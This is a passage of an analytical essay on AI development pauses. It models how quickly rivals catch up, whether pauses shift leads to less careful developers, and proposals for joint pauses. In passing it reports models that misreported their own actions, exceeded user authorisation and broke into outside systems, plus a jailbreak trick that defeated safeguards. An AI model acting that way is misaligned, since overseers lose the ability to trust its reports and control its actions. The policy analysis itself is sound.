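$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln(1+u), \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

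Here $u$ is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If $u$ is 4, the follower is then gaining four times as much from copying as from its own work.

To compare this with the lead $L$, suppose the follower had been keeping pace with the leader before the stop. It was then advancing by $a + \delta G_0$ a month, so its distance behind in months was $L = G_0/(a + \delta G_0)$. Dividing one by the other gives

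$$\frac{T^*}{L} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

The ratio of the follower's catch-up time to the leader's original lead is 1 if none of the leader's advances spread to the follower, so a six-month lead lasts six months after the leader stops. The ratio is higher the more the follower depends on copying the leader.

The AI Futures Project assumes that China is 4–8 months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up. With a six-month lead, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2 and $u$ is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies $u/(1+u)$, or 80%, of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stops. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. If it could copy nothing after the leader stopped, catching up would take more than 29 months.

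The 80% figure depends heavily on the assumed lead. For the same 12-month catch-up time, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, but only 58% if it were eight. None of these shares is measured. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement that catching up would take 12 months, so any reason to doubt the 12 months is also a reason to doubt the 80%. If diffusion supplied half of the follower's progress, the follower would take 8.3 months to close a six-month lead.

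Still, followers that depend at all on copying the leader will take longer to catch up than the length of its lead. Amodei assumed otherwise in his September essay, where he wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead (quoted by Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). That holds only for followers that would keep up their speed with nobody in front.

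### A leader that slows down

Most proposals for the United States would slow its developers without stopping them. If the leader advances by $\nu$ a month, the gap changes at the rate $\nu - a - \delta G$ and moves towards

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

If the leader's speed $\nu$ is at least as large as $a$, the speed of the follower's own research, the follower gets closer but never overtakes, because it has less and less to copy as the gap narrows. If $\nu$ is smaller than $a$, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the final milestone first. To stay in front, the leader therefore only needs to match the speed of the follower's own research, which may be far below the follower's present speed.

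In Gan's full model, which adds the growth of computing power and AI's help with research, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability on the same date. The leader could slow to that speed by devoting 0.86% of its computing power to capability research, instead of the usual 50%. It would then need about 47 months, instead of 18, to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. If the leader devoted 0.5%, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months.

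A leader just above the threshold would lose almost all of its lead along the way. If an accident then forced it to stop, the follower would pass it almost immediately.

### After a three-year pause

Suppose the leading country stops all its developers at the Automated Coder for 36 months, while a follower six months behind carries on. The follower catches up in month 12 and then has only its own research to rely on. By month 36 it has covered about a fifth of the distance to TED-AI. When the leader resumes, its computing power has doubled six times, which makes its research eight times as fast as when it stopped. By Gan's equations, the leader passes the follower again in month 38 and reaches TED-AI in month 39.6. Without the pause, it would have reached TED-AI in month 18.

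In this scenario the pause delays TED-AI by 21.6 months, and the leader still gets there first. Before then, the follower has the more capable models for about two years. In an analysis of agreements, Gan treats even a temporary lead as potentially decisive (see the next section). If the leader never resumed, the follower would reach TED-AI in about month 48, so even a permanent stop would delay it by only two and a half years.

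The leader's return to first place depends on the 13% figure. The table shows what happens if the follower does more of its own research and copies less, with the lead at the Automated Coder kept at six months. Gan calculated the catch-up times, and the last two columns follow from the same equations, assuming that the leader stops completely and its computing power keeps growing.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's pace | Months to catch a leader that stops | Month in which the follower reaches TED-AI if the leader never resumes | Longest pause after which the leader still arrives first |
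|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 | 48 | 46 months |
| 27% | 9.1 | 37 | 33 months |
| 42% | 7.6 | 31 | 24 months |
| 71% | 6.0 | 24 | 13 months |
| 100% | 4.4 | 20 | 4 months |

After a 36-month pause, the leader arrives in month 39.6 in every row, so it comes first only in the top row. The follower arrives first once its own research reaches about 23% of the leader's pace. After a one-year pause, the leader would still arrive first against a follower whose own research was 71% as fast as the leader's, although the follower would be ahead for part of the time.

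### Is 13% realistic?

Comparing computing power is one way to check the figure. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a follower at 13% of the leader's pace has about 1/58 of the leader's research compute. The real gap is smaller. According to an IFP estimate described by ChinaTalk, the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP's own policy report says about ten times. By the square-root rule, the follower's own research would run at 25% of the leader's pace with the first ratio and 32% with the second. Both are above 23%, so the follower would reach TED-AI first after a three-year pause. The leader could pause for at most about two and a half to three years and still get there first.

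But Gan chose the square root as an illustration, and a lack of computing power may slow followers more than it implies. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, cutting a company's research compute to a tenth makes its progress about six times slower. That suggests a follower with a tenfold disadvantage would move at about 17% of the leader's speed, which is close to Gan's figure and would put the leader back in front.

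The figure would also be more realistic if China lost access to American chips. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but use only ten times as much, because China can buy, smuggle and rent so much. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Gan's follower is therefore more like a China that has to rely on its own chips than like China in 2026.

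Judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, IFP estimated that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself give a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that, and IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. According to 80,000 Hours, distillation helps the Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times, and the industry estimate in IFP's report is that the lead would be about seven months longer without it.

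This gives almost the same catch-up time as Gan's model. A Chinese developer that could no longer distil would be 13 months behind the leader's original path, so it would reach the level at which the leader stopped in month 13 at the latest. After that, the follower's progress becomes very slow in Gan's model, but in IFP's reasoning it continues at the leader's old pace, 13 months late, for as long as Chinese computing power keeps growing as fast as American computing power did. The follower would then reach TED-AI in month 31 instead of month 48. A three-year American pause would delay TED-AI by 13 months, and China would be first by more than eight months.

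The truth is probably somewhere between the two. IFP's estimate removes the benefit of distillation but not of other kinds of copying. ChinaTalk thinks the other kinds matter too, and Chinese developers would also lose those benefits if American research stopped. Epoch AI adds that companies with more chips can run more automated researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. But nothing in the past few years suggests that Chinese developers would slow down as much as Gan's follower does.

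Both approaches imply that the United States would stay ahead for about a year if it stopped completely. They also imply that it could stop for about two years and still reach TED-AI first, if its chip supply kept growing and its developers could use all the new chips as soon as the pause ended. The estimates diverge for longer pauses.

### A slowdown without a stop

ChinaTalk considers a milder restriction than a full stop. It concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would erase a large part of the lead, but probably not all of it. Part of the reasoning is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

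If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth a 13-month lead, as IFP's figures suggest, each doubling is worth roughly 3.25 months. If American companies gave up three quarters of the computing power they use to improve models, their advantage would fall to fourfold and their lead without distillation to 6.5 months. If distillation still let followers close half of that gap, the lead would be a little over three months, half of what it would be without the cut.

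It is uncertain, however, how long a lead extra computing power gives. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, while IFP's ratio implies about 11 months. If the longer estimate is right, the American lead should be longer than it is, which would mean that Chinese developers gain more from copying or use their chips better than IFP assumes.

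ChinaTalk expects delays in public release to set the United States back even less, because developers who distill its models would have to wait too. Such delays do much less to slow the spread of methods, which can pass between labs through conversations and job changes while a model is still secret.

### Why a follower might be faster

Chinese developers may be better at research than their computing power suggests. Moonshot built its own training software because it did not have enough chips, and the chip analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in The Decoder, thinks a small, very talented team made up for much of the shortage with good research. If that is common, followers' own research is faster than their chip counts imply, and it would not slow down much when the leader stopped. Epoch AI doubts that developers with few chips find better methods faster. Those developers have a stronger incentive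 to look for ways to use less computing power, but developers with more chips can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, and they invented the Transformer and the first reasoning models. According to IFP, the White House asserts that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model in Thailand on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. If so, the model is weaker evidence of what a company can do without them.

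Chip supply could change the result more than talent does. Gan assumes that both countries' computing power grows fourfold a year. If China's grew sixfold, its own research would reach TED-AI in about month 40 instead of month 48, almost level with an American leader that had paused for three years. In a one-year pause, the faster growth would barely matter because it would have little time to add up.

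American export controls could slow Chinese companies' efforts to catch up. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts their use of large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that operators already providing this access may need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Analysts told Lin that Huawei's chips might fill part of the gap by 2027. Huawei still depends on foreign technology, and 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 used memory made in China. The AI Futures Project expects SMIC, China's main chipmaker, to be still catching up in 2027 and 2028. A pause that lasted into the 2030s would give Chinese chipmakers much more time to catch up.

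Theft could end a lead immediately. IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and that AI companies cannot currently prevent it. A follower with the weights could use the model to do AI research. Even so, a single theft might bring TED-AI forward by very little. If Gan's follower stole the leader's model on the first day of the pause, it would skip the 12 months of catching up but reach TED-AI only about a month sooner, in month 47, because its lack of chips would slow all the later research just as much. A theft after the leader had resumed would save the follower more time, because the stolen model would be further ahead of anything the follower could build.

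Better defences against distillation could also lengthen the catch-up time. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says its own testers now recover its models' hidden reasoning in less than 1% of attempts, down from 54%. If these defences last, Chinese developers will fall further behind before any pause begins. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so defences that slow diffusion would give a leading country more time to pause before others catch up.

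They also change how long a lead would last after the leader stops. A follower that already does nearly all its own research would lose little when the leader stops, so a ten-month lead over it would last about ten months. Doubling a longer lead measured in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's figures for 2026 would suggest, would therefore overestimate the time followers need to catch up. Anthropic, which would profit from weaker competitors, argues that acting on both chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and IFP's best case is more than two years. Even without doubling, a lead of that size would allow a long pause.

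The defences may not last. ChinaTalk reports that resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and that some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also does less to prevent copying in programming, because the customer can see the code the model writes and the tools it uses. A Chinese developer can run that code, keep what works and train on it to improve its own models at programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

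### Rival companies

A single company that pauses has much less time before rivals catch up than a country does. Its closest rivals are other American companies, which have computing power on the same scale and very little need to copy. Gan's model includes a follower that is six months behind but has as much research compute as the leader and copies nothing. This follower catches a stopped leader in 4.4 months, rather than six, because it has more chips now than the leader had when the leader did the same research. The same equations give 2.6 months for a rival three months behind. Real rivals also hire each other's researchers, which would make them catch up even faster.

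The delay to TED-AI is even smaller. If the leader stopped at the Automated Coder and never resumed, a rival three months behind with the same computing power would reach TED-AI only about one month later than the leader would have. The gap shrinks because research speeds up during takeoff, so work that takes three months at the start takes a few weeks near the end. The simple arithmetic at the beginning, in which a three-month gap allowed a three-month delay, therefore overstates the delay a company can cause by pausing alone.

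This is also why Gan's 21.6-month delay cannot apply to a pause by Anthropic alone. That scenario's three-year pause covers every developer in the leading country, including those that would gain most by continuing.

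## Whether the lead passes to less careful developers

If one company stopped for good at the Automated Coder, a close rival would reach TED-AI only about a month later than that company would have. Many opponents of partial pauses consider this worse than no delay, because they expect the rival to take fewer precautions. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that any realistic pause would leave out some countries, so capabilities research would move underground or to places with looser rules.

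Amodei writes in the September 2026 essay that one result of not building AI is that it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic had applied similar reasoning to companies in its June report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which asked the leading developers to slow down or pause together. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the report said that a pause by one company would accomplish much less, because that company would fall behind competitors that continued.

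The argument has three premises:

1. Developers that are willing to pause are more careful than the others.
2. The others carry on when the careful ones stop.
3. Whoever arrives first largely determines how things turn out.

If all three hold, a pause by only some developers may raise the risk it was meant to reduce.

### Which developers are careful

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI was partly following its own published rules. Its Preparedness Framework requires a pause in development when a model reaches "Critical" risk, and the company had put its unreleased Astra model in that category for cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it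 paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in late September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had sometimes misreported its own actions or gone beyond what the user had authorised, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute's independent AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a C to Google DeepMind. The other companies it graded, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, all got a D or lower. But the higher-graded companies are careful only relative to the others, since no company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people.

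A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November 2026 went further and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that promises to stop only if others do is harder to tell apart from its rivals, although Anthropic delayed a training run that same month without waiting for others to do the same.

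Published safety frameworks are weak evidence of what a company will do. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another for its own decisions, and he doubts that Meta or xAI would find required risk reports hard to game. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, had recently left when the company announced the August pause.

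The incidents of 2026 don't clearly show which companies are more careful either. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside computer systems. Anthropic announced its three cases after searching 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its three after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

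Chinese developers appear to be less careful than American ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often release their models' weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

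Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. The evidence is also mostly about misuse, and a model that refuses to help make a weapon might still escape its developer's control. Nobody has published a comparable measure of how well Chinese and American companies guard against that.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on who would take the lead. If Anthropic stopped alone, the lead would probably pass to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose index ratings were about the same as Anthropic's or slightly lower. If every American developer stopped, it would pass to a Chinese company, and the difference in ratings would be much larger.

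### What moves to rivals

Customers can move fastest. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within weeks it accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* reports these figures and says that some investors were reconsidering Anthropic's position as a result, while others thought large companies would take a long time to change suppliers.

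OpenAI made these gains only weeks after its August pause, so a short interruption in training does not necessarily drive customers away. Customers leave when a competitor has a better product, and delaying a training run affects products only months later.

Belrose worried that researchers would leave for places without a pause. Amodei, in a passage that Zvi quotes, says instead that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they explained this to the companies they had turned down, those companies took more interest in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's hiring, and it concerns responsible practices at a company near the front of the field. A researcher who wants to build the most capable models might well leave a company that had paused development for a year.

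How investors would react to a pause is less clear. Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81 billion, but that was before Amodei announced the six-week delay. A company that stopped for a year would probably find it much harder to raise that much. But it would keep its existing chips, so it would fall less far behind than its loss of customers might suggest.

AI developers have responded inconsistently to their rivals' pauses. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training by early September, and Fortune (2026) described them as competing to look the most attentive to safety. Yet Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's Astra that month, days after Amodei called for a slowdown. It also launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reports that President Trump, Nvidia's Jensen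 Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected the calls to slow down.

A few hours after Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The second would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability.

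OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and will publish its own progress on it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports the argument that shared standards would keep the more careful companies from losing out.

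These proposals would not yet restrain anyone. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among developers, whereas Amodei wants a law. Neither company proposes to stop development.

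Rivals are less likely to join a pause if they suspect the motives behind it. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after its June report, and Fudan University quotes an analyst who asked whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that when both companies made their proposals in November, some users accused them of wanting protection from Google, China and open-source competitors. So far, the evidence supports the premise that other developers carry on when one pauses. Short pauses have sometimes led to other short pauses, but no leading developer has stopped for long because another did.

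### What being first must achieve

The order in which developers reach a given level of AI capability matters most if the first can prevent the others from reaching it dangerously. It might use its AI to build defences against other AIs or to enforce rules on their developers. Otherwise, a less careful developer reaches the same level a few months later and can still cause a catastrophe, so the careful developer's lead has only provided those few months to prepare.

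Anthropic's account of the competition with China is closer to this second picture. Anthropic writes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It expects the contest to continue, but still considers the lead essential because the country that builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. It also fears that AI could replace the human enforcers on whom authoritarian governments have always depended. As an example of when a few months would have mattered, it says that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first use of a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks.

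An authoritarian government careful enough to keep its AI under perfect control could still use it to stay in power permanently. A pause that lowered the risk of losing control of AI could therefore raise the risk of dictatorship by letting such a government take the lead. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks supporters of slowing down have been too reluctant to admit this.

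It is not obvious, however, how a small lead would become lasting dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and every other source of national power. Bauschard adds that if AI does become strong enough to outweigh all of those, it is unclear why the United States should expect to remain in control of it. The people who put the most weight on who builds transformative AI first usually expect very fast progress after AI automates its own research, which is also when they expect AI to be hardest to control.

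### When a partial pause raises the risk

Even if all three premises are true, a partial pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a careful developer will arrive first unless it pauses. Let $p_0$ be the chance of catastrophe in that case, $p_1$ the chance if it pauses and still arrives first, and $p_2$ the chance if the rival arrives first. If the pause hands first place to the rival with probability $q$, it lowers the overall risk when

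$$(1-q)\,p_1 + q\,p_2 < p_0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_2 - p_1}$$

Carlsmith gives an example of two countries in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the other does. Suppose that a pause would let your country reduce its 50% to 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The pause then lowers the risk as long as the chance that it lets the other country build superintelligence first is less than two-thirds. The threshold is this high because the pause lowers the risk by 20 percentage points if your country is still first, but raises it by only 10 if the other country is.

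If the rival were truly reckless, with a 90% chance of catastrophe, the limit would fall to one third. If the pause also achieved little, and reduced the 50% only to 45%, the limit would be 11%. So people who agree about all three premises can still disagree about a partial pause, because they differ over how much safety a developer can gain in the time. (The formula counts only catastrophe, so anyone who also fears the rival's victory for political reasons will accept a lower $q$.)

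### A race between equally careful teams

The best-known formal model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus $s$ wins. Its AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

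A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ is called enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader takes precautions $s$, the follower can win only by taking slightly fewer than $s - \Delta$, which is then also its chance of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is $(1-e)s$. The follower therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

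$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)\,s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity, the leader can take precautions of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its precautions to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

All the teams in this model have the same preferences, and the follower takes fewer precautions than the leader only because it is behind. If real developers are like this, a company that looks careful while it is ahead may become less careful after losing its lead, and the company that overtakes it may become more careful. A pause would then be most dangerous if it ended with the two teams level, because when $\Delta$ is zero and there is any enmity between them, neither takes any precautions.

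Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's plan to publish its perplexity figures. But OpenAI wants the figures as a basis for common rules, which their model doesn't include. The model also leaves out the passage of time, so it cannot show what happens when a leader stops for a year and then resumes.

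### Two countries in Gan's simulations

Gan simulates such a pause, with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower races throughout, and its safety research adds knowledge half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. The middle columns split that chance by which country's AI is the cause, and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

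| What the leading country does | World's risk if the first arrival ends the danger | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | World's risk if both countries continue to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
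| Uses 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

In the second column, a pause by the leader alone reduces the risk from 80% to 29%, whereas Belrose's argument implies the risk would rise. The leader pauses at the Automated Coder, when models are still relatively safe. The follower takes the full 12 months to catch up, and the leader then resumes with four times as many chips and an extra year of safety knowledge, and reaches TED-AI first. If the leader spends the year serving customers instead of doing safety research, the risk falls only to 71%, so most of the benefit comes from the research.

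The results for the last two policies do support Belrose. Without a follower, a lag on research models would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 68%, and a monthly cap would lower it to 65%. With the follower racing, both policies raise the world's risk above that of an open race. They slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when models are most capable. The follower catches up until its models are nearly as capable, then runs them for longer and with less safety knowledge. Minimum shares of computing power (the fourth row) spread the delay over the whole period and avoid most of this problem.

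The follower never overtakes the leader under the monthly cap or the lag. A careful leader can therefore make the world less safe by slowing down, even if it stays first. Gan finds the same when the leader uses a constant share of its computing power for capability research and leaves its safety research unchanged. The risk is lowest, at 57%, when that share is 2.5%. If the leader cuts the share to 0.85%, it still arrives first, but the risk rises to 72%, most of it from the follower.

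### How much depends on the inputs

These percentages come from a scenario that Gan chose, and they depend heavily on its inputs. If the chance of catastrophe for a single country at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the risk in an open race between the two countries would be 28% instead of 80%.

Gan also had to assume how productive safety research is, and chose a level at which a 12-month pause, with computing power frozen, would lower a single country's risk from 75% to about 40%, the AI Futures Project's figure for a cap on risk. Much of the fall from 80% to 29% therefore comes from a judgement about a different policy. If safety research were much less productive, the results of the leader's pause would be closer to those of the pause in which it only serves customers.

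The effect and best timing of the leader's pause also depend on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff lasted 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the pause would reduce the risk from 87% to 49%, and the best time to start it would be month 15 instead of the beginning.

The most important assumption is that the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from both countries. Gan suggests it might do this through some defensive intervention, but the model includes no mechanism for it. In the last column of the table, the follower also goes on to reach TED-AI, and the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. Racing ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because the less careful country reaches TED-AI in every case.

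So these results cannot settle whether a partial pause would make the world safer. They do show that the effect on risk depends on how the leader slows down. Even with the same follower, an early stop devoted to safety research and a gradual slowdown near the end can move the world's risk in opposite directions.

### Spending a lead or racing for one

Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a developer uses its head start for safety work and resumes before anyone passes it, from "dropping out of the race". The argument that pausing lets less careful developers take the lead applies mainly to dropping out, because a developer that burns its lead gives up only its head start. Gan's 12-month pause is the longest the leader can take without the follower overtaking it.

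A larger lead allows a longer pause. Gan finds that if the leader's methods and model outputs spread half as fast, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the world's risk would fall to 18% instead of 29%. A single company could pause for far less time, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that none of them can realistically slow down alone.

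A company might conclude that it should race now to build a lead that would let it slow down later. Carlsmith points out that if all companies reason this way, none gets far enough ahead to slow down for long. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's success encourages others to copy its safety practices. Zvi replies that Anthropic's success also encourages them to race to superintelligence, and that a company could set the same example from second place. Anthropic writes that close competition between American and Chinese companies would push both to release models sooner and with fewer precautions.

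When a careful leader keeps racing, less careful developers copy its advances and get closer to dangerous capabilities too. If the leader paused, they would slow down because they would have nobody to copy.

Safety knowledge can spread too. In Gan's baseline, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94% risk when both countries continue to TED-AI. The risk would be 62% if the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, or 47% if the follower instead adopted half of the leader's progress on safety. A developer that pauses, or drops out altogether, can still do safety research and publish it for its rivals to use. Carlsmith warns that such research sometimes reveals secrets about how the models work that could help the rivals go faster.

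## When all leading developers pause together

A pause by every developer near the frontier can delay transformative AI by as long as the pause lasts, minus whatever time developers make up afterwards with the computing power they have accumulated. When a company or country pauses alone, the delay can last only until the next developer builds transformative AI.

The delay still depends on who stays outside the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time to reach the present frontier. An outsider with few chips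 might take much longer to get from there to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental work.

A country can also sign an agreement and keep developing AI in secret. This gets easier every year because better training methods reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs. And if the agreement collapses, the race starts again. The two most detailed proposals for a joint pause address these problems very differently.

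### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A, a scenario the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. According to Gan's summary, AI improves slowly until 2035, when it matches top human experts, and both countries then pause until 2040.

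The agreement is meant to delay superintelligence by ten years, although the pause itself would last only five. Transformative AI would come before the pause. TED-AI would arrive around 2035, at least five years later than without the agreement, and the countries would then pause to prepare for what comes next. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

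Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to the scenario, explains how the two governments would check on each other. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, and all are in the United States, China or countries under their influence. The governments would let these companies sell only to licensed customers. They would also trace the chips already in use, most of which sit in data centres too large to hide, and move them to sites the other country may audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments would locate 98.5% of existing chips this way.

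It also estimates that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion with those chips. Gan's equations give a similar result. A project with 1.5% of a leading developer's chips would take about 15 years to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI if it used all of them for research, never added more and could copy nothing.

But a hidden project could copy any new methods that other developers published, whereas it could not use chips in an audited data centre. Plan A therefore tries to slow algorithmic progress and relies mainly on additional computing power to improve models, while also limiting how fast that computing power grows.

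Some commenters on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* doubt that Plan A slows research enough. One argues that researchers who can publish freely will probably find a learning method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wants to make spreading such knowledge a crime. The AI Futures Project replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. Another commenter points out that if only the American and Chinese governments had such a method, each could use it without the other knowing.

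A Lightcone employee who worked on the scenario would restrict chips more tightly and let research continue. Researchers would then have fewer chips for experiments, which the employee thinks could often add 15 to 30 years of delay by itself. The employee gives no calculation for this estimate, but the evidence that progress depends on experiments makes the idea plausible.

The AI Futures Project does not want a pause of that length, mainly because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The longer an agreement lasts, the more time a hidden project has, and the cheaper dangerous training becomes.

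Plan A also includes a way to limit the damage if the agreement fails. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could control kill switches in the other's new data centres, or both could build them on foreign soil (the United States in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada), where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. If the agreement broke down, each country would destroy the computing power the other had added since the agreement, so neither could use it to race faster than before. Neither government seems likely to accept this, and a country that expected the agreement to fail might be tempted to strike first.

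### Stopping earlier and for longer

Scher and colleagues want governments to halt AI development before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. The AI Futures Project calls their proposal Plan S. The pause would have no set end date and could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a single cautious project under international monitoring.

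The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would allow more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models, including some whose training exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations).

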